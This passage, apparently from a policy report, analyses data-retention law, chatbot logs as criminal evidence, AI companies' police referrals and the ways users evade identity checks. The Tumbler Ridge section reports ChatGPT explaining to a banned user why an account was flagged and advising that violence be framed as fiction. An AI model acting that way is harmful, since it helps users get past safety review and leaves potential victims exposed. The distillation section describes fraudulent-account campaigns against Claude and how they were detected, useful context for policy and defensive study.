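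The Court required a judge to approve a request for a name only when the authority could combine the name with what the person shared and so draw precise conclusions about their private life. In Hadopi's system, approval becomes necessary when someone has been caught repeatedly and the authority is considering referring the case to prosecutors.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) complained that the Court had authorized mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes. EDRi's *A complete U-turn in jurisprudence* also criticized Szpunar's proposal to widen IP address retention. The critics are right that the threshold fell a long way, from serious crime to file sharing. Still, a system that can only identify who held an address is less intrusive than one that can reconstruct a month of someone's life. One company holds all the databases, though, so this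 limit depends on software that the company runs and that a future legislature can order it to change.

| Retention measure | After Tele2 and Watson (2016) | After La Quadrature du Net (2020) | After La Quadrature du Net II (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data, to fight crime | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Everyone's traffic and location data, for national security | Not yet examined | Lawful during a serious threat | No change |
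| Everyone's source network addresses | Not examined separately | Lawful for serious crime | Lawful for any crime if strictly separated |
| Everyone's civil identity | Not examined separately | Lawful for any crime | No change |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Lawful for serious crime | Lawful for serious crime | No change |

### Two rulings from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The CJEU treats the Convention as a minimum standard when it interprets corresponding rights in the Charter. Two of the Strasbourg court's rulings concern opposite extremes of retained data, a customer's name and the full content of messages.

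In *Breyer v. Germany*, two German civil liberties activists challenged a law that made phone companies record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. On January 30, 2020, the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that the law did not violate the right to private life. The judges considered the interference limited because the records contained no calls or locations and could not be used to build a profile of a customer. They accepted that registration makes investigations simpler and faster. Criminals could get around it with false names or foreign cards, but the judges left the legislature to decide whether it was still worthwhile.

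The dissenting judge, Carlo Ranzoni, found the safeguards on access too weak. The disagreement matters because a name is harmless mainly when it is not connected to anything else. Police who ask who owns a phone number usually got the number from another record, and the name lets them link that record to a person.

*Podchasov v. Russia* concerned a law that required messaging services to store all metadata for a year and all content for six months, and to give the security services any information needed to decrypt it. In 2017 the Federal Security Service demanded this decryption information from the messaging app Telegram for six users. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users. Anton Podchasov, who used the app, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

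On February 13, 2024, the judges unanimously found a violation. They objected to the storage of everyone's content, the security services' access to it without adequate safeguards, and a decryption duty that could not be confined to suspects. They held that these rules together impaired the "very essence" of the right to private life. The 2006 Directive had avoided that finding in Luxembourg because it excluded content. Podchasov's case involved private messages between people and unusually broad powers for the security services, so it does not settle whether a narrower law on content would fail. But a government would have a much weaker legal case for making companies store everyone's content than for making them store metadata.

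### The case for retention

Governments have lost most of these cases but have not changed their minds, and some of their arguments are good.

One argument for retention concerns crimes committed entirely online. A burglar may leave fingerprints or be seen by a neighbor, but someone who shares images of child abuse may leave only an IP address. Many providers reassign addresses between customers and do not need records of old assignments for billing. Unless the law requires providers to keep those records, police may find an address but never learn who used it. The CJEU relied on this argument in 2020 when it allowed general retention of IP addresses.

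Governments also invoke the rights of victims. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the duty to protect children from abuse could justify general retention. The CJEU agreed that states must investigate crimes against the person effectively, but held that this duty cannot justify keeping traffic and location data on practically the whole population when most of them have no link to any crime.

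The alternatives the Court prefers also have weaknesses. A preservation order cannot recover data that a company has already deleted. Targeted retention requires the authorities to know in advance whose records will matter, but first-time offenders will not be on any list. Choosing areas by crime rate puts people under surveillance because of where they live, and the areas can grow until retention is barely targeted. According to Berthélémy and Lund, the geographical criteria in Belgium's 2022 law cover almost the entire country. Belgium's Constitutional Court accepted those criteria in 2024.

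None of this proves that general retention solves many crimes that other methods would not. The CJEU has never required such proof, because in 2014 it found retained records useful enough to make retention a suitable measure and then decided the case on necessity.

### The Szpunar opinion and the Commission's plan

Belgium has had two retention laws annulled after CJEU rulings and is now defending its third. The third law requires companies to keep user data for 12 months, according to a summary MLex (2026) published on the day of the Advocate General's opinion. Five actions against the law reached the Constitutional Court, which asked the CJEU about rules on records kept to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. The case is *Académie Fiscale and Others*, C-661/24, and Szpunar is again the Advocate General.

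Szpunar's opinion of September 3, 2026 sides with the Belgian government in principle but with its opponents on most details. He proposes extending the 2024 reasoning from network addresses to all traffic and location data. General retention could then be lawful for any purpose listed in the 2002 directive, including fighting crime, if the law ensured a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different categories of data and prevented their combined use throughout the retention period. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) adds that retention would have to stay within what is strictly necessary.

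Several of the Belgian rules fail Szpunar's test. They let companies keep a very broad set of data without requiring real separation. They also let companies decide in some circumstances which records they need and whether to keep them longer, so customers cannot tell from the law what will happen to their data. Szpunar adds that a national court cannot leave unlawful rules in force while the legislature writes new ones.

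His reasons are partly practical. As Berthélémy and Lund describe the opinion, the Court's exceptions have forced companies to keep several overlapping sets of records, one for each permitted purpose, which is burdensome and increases the risk of breaches and misuse. A single set with strong technical protection might be safer than three. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the Court created this complexity by adding exceptions and could reduce it by returning to stricter rules. They add that the Court has always treated storage as an interference, whether or not anyone looks at the data.

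Location data is the hardest problem for Szpunar's approach. A network address reveals little when stored separately from other data, but four weeks of a phone's location history can by itself show where the owner lives, works and spends the night. Even if a company stored locations under a code instead of a name, the home and workplace would often identify the person. Investigators also want these records mainly to combine them, so they can learn, for example, which phone was near a robbery, whom its owner called afterwards and who that owner is. Separation that prevented this would make the records much less useful to the police. If the police can undo the separation on request, however, it is an access safeguard, and in *SpaceNet* the Court held that access safeguards cannot justify excessive retention.

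The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Berthélémy and Lund published their analysis on November 20, 2026, urging the judges to reject it. The Court followed Szpunar in the Hadopi case, so it could plausibly follow him at least partly here, but extending that ruling to location data would be a much bigger step.

No EU-wide law has replaced the 2006 Directive, but the European Commission has been working on a new retention law. In April 2025, EDRi expected a proposal in 2026, and in late November Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans". If the judges adopt Szpunar's approach, the Commission could try again to require retention of everyone's traffic and location data, this time in separate databases. If they reject it, a general retention duty aimed at crime could cover only customers' identities and network addresses.

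## What retained records add to investigations

The Court of Justice accepted that retained records are useful without asking how many crimes they help solve. That number depends on whether investigators use the records for a lookup or a search.

In a lookup, investigators already have a name, an account or a network address, and ask the provider for the matching records. This works only if the provider still has the records and something connects the account to a real person. If investigators act quickly, a preservation order may be enough. In the United States, an agency can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, as Anthropic explains in its report on government requests. General retention helps only when the provider would have deleted the records before the request arrived.

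In a search, someone goes through everyone's records to find people nobody suspects yet. This requires records on the whole population, a reliable description of what a dangerous person's records look like, and enough staff to examine every hit. Legislators designed telecom retention mainly for lookups. Banks' transaction monitoring and AI companies' safety classifiers are used for searches.

### German police with and without retention

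German phone companies had to retain traffic data from 2008 until the Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law then looked for signs that the police were solving fewer crimes. *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* ("Gaps in protection after the end of data retention"; Albrecht, 2012) summarizes the results. The researchers could not run a controlled experiment, so they studied crime statistics and individual cases, interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges, and compared Germany with Austria, which had not yet introduced retention, and Switzerland, which had practiced it for about ten years.

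The researchers found no change in clearance rates (the share of recorded offences that the police consider solved) that they could connect to retention, even for the offences where investigators said they needed the data most. Comparisons with Austria and Switzerland showed no meaningful differences either. Swiss police had much the same trouble as German police catching fraudsters who phone elderly people and pose as relatives.

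But investigators from every department considered past traffic data indispensable, especially when a call or message was the only link between offender and victim. They thought preservation orders were a poor substitute. Without retention, they requested data sooner and more often, tapped more phones, and switched earlier to open methods, which can alert the other members of a criminal network. The extra phone tapping complicates the privacy argument. Ending retention spared the whole population a modest intrusion, but it may have exposed a few people to a much worse one, because a tap captures what people say.

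Albrecht is skeptical of arguments from single cases. A case supports retention only if the data existed, would have produced a lead and could have been tied to a person, and if the case resembles other serious ones. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had compiled a list of investigations hampered by missing data. Albrecht's team checked the killings on that list and concluded that traffic data could not have been decisive in any of them. Three of the killings had led to a conviction for murder or manslaughter within a year.

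### What clearance rates can and cannot show

German police record roughly 6 million offences a year. If retained data solved 6,000 more of them, the clearance rate would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Albrecht acknowledges that only a drastic fall would have been visible. The German result therefore makes a large effect on crime in general unlikely, but retained data could still solve thousands of cases, some of them serious.

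Clearance rates also change for reasons unrelated to retention laws. A wave of online fraud from abroad lowers the rate even if the police work as well as before. A case counts as solved when the police name a suspect, whether or not a court convicts. The European Parliament's research service encountered these problems when it compiled national figures for *General data retention effects on crime* (2020). The paper warns that the figures can show trends within a country but not differences between countries, some of which publish no clearance rates. The researchers could not establish a direct correlation between clearance rates and retention laws.

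Maennig and Wilhelm (2023), in *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*, asked instead whether retention prevents crime. They used data from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019, and took advantage of the fact that countries introduced and repealed retention in different years. For each region with a new law, they calculated:

effect = (change in crime in the region with the law) − (change over the same years in regions without it yet)

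If crime fell by 10 percent in the first group and by 2 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 8 percent. The estimates are adjusted for income, unemployment, age, education and population density, and the analysis was repeated for countries that repealed their laws. The table gives the estimated change in crime, in percent. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

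| Years after the change | All crime, law introduced | Property crime, law introduced | All crime, law repealed | Property crime, law repealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1* | −0.9* | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| 1 | −4.9 | −3.6* | +4.1 | +8.3 |
| 2 | −8.3 | −8.2 | +4.3 | +8.9 |
| 3 | −9.7 | −7.3* | +3.8* | +9.6 |

This is the best quantitative evidence in favor of retention, and the pattern is striking because crime fell after retention began and rose after its repeal. But the result calls for caution, since the more common statistical method showed the opposite, a small increase in crime after retention began. Maennig and Wilhelm reject that method because almost half of the individual effects entered its average with a negative weight, which can reverse the sign. Their reason is sound, but a finding that depends this heavily on the choice of method needs confirmation.

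The laws were also national, so the 147 regions represent only 12 countries' experience. Maennig and Wilhelm treated each region as separate evidence when calculating their margins of error, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. In a check that leaves out long-term trends, their estimate for all crime after three years shrinks from 9.7 to 5.9 percent. The property-crime column in that check is identical to the one in the main results, which looks like a copying error.

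It is also unclear why retention would have this effect. *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (University of Hamburg, 2026) reports that clearance rates rose only slightly, and Maennig attributes most of the reduction in crime to offenders' greater fear of being caught. That is plausible for fraud, which offenders often commit by phone or online. It is harder to believe that burglars stole 8 percent less because they were following telecom legislation. Maennig adds that the effect may fade as offenders develop new routines.

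The study found no effect on violent crime, but the groups of regions had already begun to diverge before the laws changed, so the comparison is unreliable. The study had too little data to test for an effect on cybercrime. The evidence is therefore weakest for the crimes that governments mention most often when they ask for retention.

### Requests, session logs and lost addresses

The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive* (2011) reached a more favorable conclusion from thinner evidence. It found that retained data provided vital evidence for solving crimes, according to Wired-Gov's *Commission evaluates the Directive on retention of telecommunications data* (2011). Cecilia Malmström, the responsible commissioner, pointed to an average of 148,000 requests a year in each of 20 countries and argued that the police would not spend money on so many requests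 if the data were useless.

Bits of Freedom's *European Commission top 10 misleading statements on data retention* (2011) replied that half of the requests came from Poland, whose rules allowed extensive abuse. Without Poland, the average falls to about 78,000. More importantly, the number of requests measures how often officers wanted data, not how often it helped. Albrecht notes that only a third of member states contributed to the evaluation, and that the figures did not separate retained data from records companies kept anyway for billing, or successful requests from useless ones.

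From 2007, Denmark required internet providers to keep a more detailed log of customers' sessions, including the network addresses that their devices contacted. Providers could sample one data packet in 500 instead of logging every connection. The police could make little use of the records, and the Justice Ministry abolished session logging in 2014. AI agents' logs could present a similar difficulty, because a record of every tool call is of little use if nobody can tell who started the agent.

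The case for keeping network addresses is stronger, as the Court of Justice recognized. In a chapter of *Eyes Everywhere* (Tuchtfeld, Risini and Gašperin Wischhoff, 2025), Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, argues for a minimum retention period to protect victims. According to German government figures for 2021, the police received about 62,000 relevant reports from the United States about child abuse material and failed to identify a suspect in about 2,150 of them because no provider still had the address record. That is only about 3 percent, but each of those reports could concern a child who is still being abused.

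These figures support a narrow rule on IP addresses much better than a broad one on calls and locations. They don't show how many of the 2,150 suspects the police would have caught, since an IP address leads only to a subscriber, who may share the connection with flatmates or café customers. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) argues in *Data retention* that only a comprehensive, independent evaluation can determine how much retention is strictly necessary. In April 2026, the German government was drafting a new law that would require three months of storage, according to the University of Hamburg.

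### What bank monitoring has achieved

Banks search their customers' records on a far larger scale. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of banks' reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10 percent of the reports they received.

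The 4 percent figure probably understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A report that no one read when it arrived may become useful three years later, when an agent searches for a suspect's name. The reports may be more useful for these searches than as alerts. The low follow-up rate also reflects the banks' incentives. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a suspicious customer but risks little by reporting an innocent one, so it reports whenever in doubt. A law that penalized AI companies for failing to report dangerous users would give them the same incentive.

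Ronald Pol tried to measure the results of the whole anti-money-laundering system in a 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* Pol estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion in criminal income each year, or 0.1 percent, while companies spend about $300 billion on compliance, or $100 for every dollar recovered.

Nobody knows how much criminals earn, so the 0.1 percent is a rough guess. But even if they earned only a third of the estimated amount, the authorities would still be recovering just 0.3 percent. A better criticism is that recovering money is only one of the system's aims. A check that keeps a drug trafficker from opening an account recovers nothing, and neither does a report that sends a fraudster to prison after the money is gone. Pol compares the cost of the entire system with just one of its benefits. Defenders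 of the estimate can reply that governments have not measured the other benefits well enough to show that they justify the cost.

### Chatbot conversations as evidence

Governments have so far made few requests for AI companies' records, but the number is growing quickly. The table gives OpenAI's counts of requests from authorities. The 2026 counts come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. "Non-content" requests cover account details and metadata.

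| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 17 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 84 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not listed |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 to 309 within a year, and then to 794 half a year later, which is still a tiny number for a service as widely used as ChatGPT. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. The counts do not show how many requests failed because OpenAI had already deleted the data, which is the figure legislators would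 most need when considering a retention mandate.

In the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. There are certainly more, because the police do not have to present everything they collect.

In criminal cases, the conversations often come from the suspect's own phone. Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars. Schaefer let them search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches.

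In another case, federal agents with a search warrant found Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude on his devices. Heppner, a financial executive, had asked it about possible defense strategies. He argued that the conversations were privileged, like talks with a lawyer. The judge disagreed in February 2026 because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) reports that the judge also rejected a claim under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. A jury convicted Heppner in May.

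The questions people ask a chatbot can reveal their state of mind more directly than phone records. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* reports that Florida prosecutors cited questions a murder suspect allegedly asked days before two students disappeared, including what happens to a person put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. Such evidence can mislead, since novelists and worried people ask odd questions too. It is most convincing alongside other evidence, such as damaged cars or a missing roommate.

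A retention mandate would have added nothing in Schaefer's or Heppner's case, because the conversations were still on their devices. If a suspect has deleted the chats, investigators who identify the suspect before the usual 30-day deletion period ends can still have the provider preserve the chats. A mandate would therefore mainly help when a suspect deletes the chats and the police take longer than that to identify the suspect. Neither the Post's 12 cases nor OpenAI's counts show how common that is.

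### Searches that providers already run

Providers also look through users' conversations without a police request. OpenAI reports child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. One user can generate several reports, so there were fewer suspects than reports.

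Companies have also traced organized misuse from records they already had. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those reports revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a group of accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work.

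No law required OpenAI to keep the records behind either investigation. Its staff could also compare accounts across the whole service and ban them at once, which a police force searching an archive could not do. These successes show that logs are useful, but they are weak evidence that providers need to keep them longer. OpenAI chooses which investigations to publish, and it has not said how many it had to abandon because the relevant logs were gone.

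Since 2026 OpenAI has also referred more users to the police when it fears violence. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says these referrals help disrupt violent plots but gives no figures for arrests, individual countries or earlier quarters.

Individual cases suggest that referrals can work. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user, Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Waldvogel and De Vynck recount that local police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

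Rijo describes a less clear case in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer after OpenAI reported his conversations about killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the court cannot tell whether the chatbot encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions, which can make an incomplete log worse for the accused than no log.

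### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June.

*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers examined the account, decided to ban it and considered telling the police, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules required for a referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff had wanted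 to alert the police.

OpenAI had the conversations, and its staff had read them eight months before the attack. The failure, if it was one, was that OpenAI did not refer the account to the police. A longer retention period would not have changed that decision, but a lower threshold for referrals would have, and O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the account under its current rules. Nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented the attack.

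O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after the shooter's name became public. The journalist Mark Follman, who reviewed much of the chat history for Mother Jones magazine, found that ChatGPT had explained, in the second account's chats, why the first account was flagged and had advised presenting violence as fiction. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

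If OpenAI had required a passport from every user, it might have recognized Van Rootselaar as a banned user, unless the passport was borrowed. It would have had to check everyone because it could not know in advance which new customers had been banned. Better matching of phone numbers, devices and payment details might have achieved the same with data OpenAI already held. O'Leary promises stronger detection of returning users but does not say how it will work.

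Missing records do not seem to have hindered the investigation after the attack either. In September 2026 a police spokesman told The Canadian Press that every company asked for data had complied. DW reports that the province and survivors are suing OpenAI for negligence, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. Both give AI companies good reason to report more users.

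### When dangerous users are rare

Lower thresholds catch more dangerous people but also more harmless ones, and the second group grows much faster. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A detector catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which would be an excellent performance. It flags 990 dangerous users and 999,999 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is:

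990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1 percent

About 1,010 of every 1,011 flagged users are harmless. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million, one-thousandth of the earlier rate.

Human review helps, and a large company can afford it. At ten minutes per user, reviewing a million flagged accounts would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 83 people. If the reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real cases, they would refer 891 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones to the police. More than nine in ten referrals would still concern someone harmless, and each could send armed officers to that person's home.

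OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter suggest that its reviewers are much stricter than this. Strict reviewers refer fewer harmless users but miss more dangerous ones, as they arguably did in June 2025. OpenAI can count its false alarms, at least roughly, by examining the accounts it flags, but it cannot count the dangerous users it misses unless they later do something that makes the news. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular figures.

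A longer archive can make a search less accurate. If the detector examined each month's conversations separately and made independent errors, searching a year of records would flag about 12 million harmless users instead of one million. It would catch at most 10 more of the 1,000 users the search is meant to find, because the detector already catches 990 of them in a single month.

A flag is much more likely to be correct once the police have narrowed the field. Suppose they know that one of 100 people committed a crime, and they run the same detector on those 100 people's records. It flags the offender 99 percent of the time and an average of 0.1 innocent people, so a flagged person is the offender about 91 percent of the time.

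## How users get around identity checks and logging

Someone who wants to avoid an identity check or a log can run an open-weight model, use a service in a country without the rule, buy access from a reseller, have another person or company sign up for them, or split the work among several providers. The table gives rough costs for each route. The rental price is based on $2 per chip-hour.

| Route | Money | Skill | Model quality | Rule that would reach it |
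|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Free to download; about $2,700 to rent eight chips for a week | Moderate | Months behind the best closed models | Identity checks on small compute rentals; nothing for a user's own hardware |
| Foreign or unregulated service | Often free | Very little | Varies by service | An agreement between governments, or blocking the service |
| Reseller | Sometimes less than the official price | Very little | The same model, if the reseller is honest | A duty to identify the reseller's customers |
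| Front person or company | A fee, or the cost of running a company | Little for one account, much more for a company | Unchanged | Beneficial-owner checks |
| Several providers | Several accounts or contracts | Moderate | Unchanged for separate requests, worse for training one large model | Records that providers share or report to one authority |

### Open-weight models and foreign services

When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company can log their prompts, and a government cannot recall copies they have already downloaded. The main drawback is that the model is weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

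If that three-month gap still holds and a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January, an open-weight model will have it around April. Until then, a mandate on closed models can keep the capability from people who refuse to identify themselves. After April, the mandate affects only those who can't or don't want to run the open model. It always covers the newest capabilities, but older ones remain dangerous. Three months is also very short for legislation. The EU postponed its logging duties for hiring and credit systems by 16 months.

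The average may understate how far open-weight models lag in the most worrying uses, since a model can do well on public benchmarks and still fail at a long cyberattack or an unusual problem in biology. A one-year gap would make a mandate considerably more useful. But users can make up for a weaker model by giving it more computing power. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They warn that this makes open-weight models more attractive to malicious users, who then don't need to defeat a closed model's safeguards. Extra computing power helps only up to a point, so it shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

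A foreign service is easier to use than a downloaded model, but it may also check the user's identity. Someone who moves to a Chinese chatbot to avoid an American passport check may have to register with a phone number tied to a real name, and the Chinese authorities could then obtain the conversation. That would deter a dissident more than an American fraudster, whom Chinese police are unlikely to pursue. American investigators would need help from abroad to get the records.

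### Resold accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building do, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes resellers that advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. A Korean column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), puts the resale price at about 10 percent of the official one, so customers save money by evading the rules.

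A reseller can read everything its users send, and they have no easy way to confirm that the answers come from Claude and not from a cheaper model.

The largest known customers are AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

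Those totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by checking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. A log of any single account would have been much less informative.

The US government has made similar accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. It describes teams of developers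 sharing premium subscriptions, and intermediaries that automatically obscure information about the user. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them, so the government's accusations may not be fully independent of Anthropic's.

A House committee report found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

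A passport check on every account would raise the resellers' costs. If each of the 24,000 accounts had needed a different person's passport, and each person had charged $20, the total would have been $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. An AI developer could afford that, but would have more trouble recruiting 24,000 people without anyone reporting it. A small reseller that charges a tenth of the official price might go out of business.

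Closing this route could also make open-weight models weaker, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and Anthropic attributes a significant part of their progress to it. If they are right, effective checks on resellers would make a mandate on closed models matter for longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

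### Megaspeed and chips rented abroad

Companies can front for other companies on a much larger scale. Until November 2026, American export rules did not fully cover Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, although since 2023 the rules had restricted shipments of chips acquired on those companies' behalf. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia gave Megaspeed a sought-after endorsement within four days of its creation.

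Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Many involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes one entry, a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, under an agreement to supply computing power from overseas data centers.

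The total overstates the business that Megaspeed completed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the figure includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, and that Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary export licenses. The records do not show Chinese companies using the chips remotely, or any chips reaching China. Free Malaysia Today carries a separate Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but that link alone does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

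*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies it considers affiliates on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, and that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Apex went on the list the same day. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American rules, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Apex would have been easy to identify as a Chinese customer because Alibaba owned it. But an identity check alone would not have stopped the rental, because no rule clearly prohibited it. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for large arrangements of this kind.

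Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later imports that Bloomberg found. Records reviewed by Reuters suggest one possible source. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary listed an $804 million order for Blackwell systems from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. If Nvidia checked only its direct customers, it could have refused to sell to Megaspeed while a server maker still delivered Nvidia chips there.

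An office visit might have raised questions that company documents did not. When AFP reporters went to Megaspeed's Singapore office in November, they saw no staff, and neighbors said nobody had come or gone for months. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) also reports that the registered address of its Thai company was a two-desk office in a coworking space. But an empty office is weak evidence, because a cloud company's staff and machines may be elsewhere.

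Customers also react before a rule takes effect. In early November, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected new restrictions, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The November rule's 90-day deadline for existing arrangements limited the benefit of reserving early.

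### Work split among providers

A company that one provider refuses, or that expects to cross a reporting threshold, can split its work among several providers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it straightforward for a single provider to check its customers but difficult for providers to coordinate, because each has billing records only for its own machines. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperate. Its accuracy falls when a customer distributes the training, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

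Some tasks are easier to split across providers than others. Ten thousand separate questions can go to five chatbots with no loss of quality, but training one large model at five sites is slower and harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A shared customer register would therefore add most in ordinary use of finished models, where providers now have the least visibility. That would also be the most intrusive version of a register, because it would connect a person's accounts across every service. Anthropic shares a narrower set of technical indicators about suspected distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

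### What happened with phone cards

Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards is the closest precedent for identity checks on AI users. Both cover a cheap service with millions of ordinary customers, and an offender can avoid both by using someone else's account. In *Breyer*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted such a law but acknowledged that criminals could evade it.

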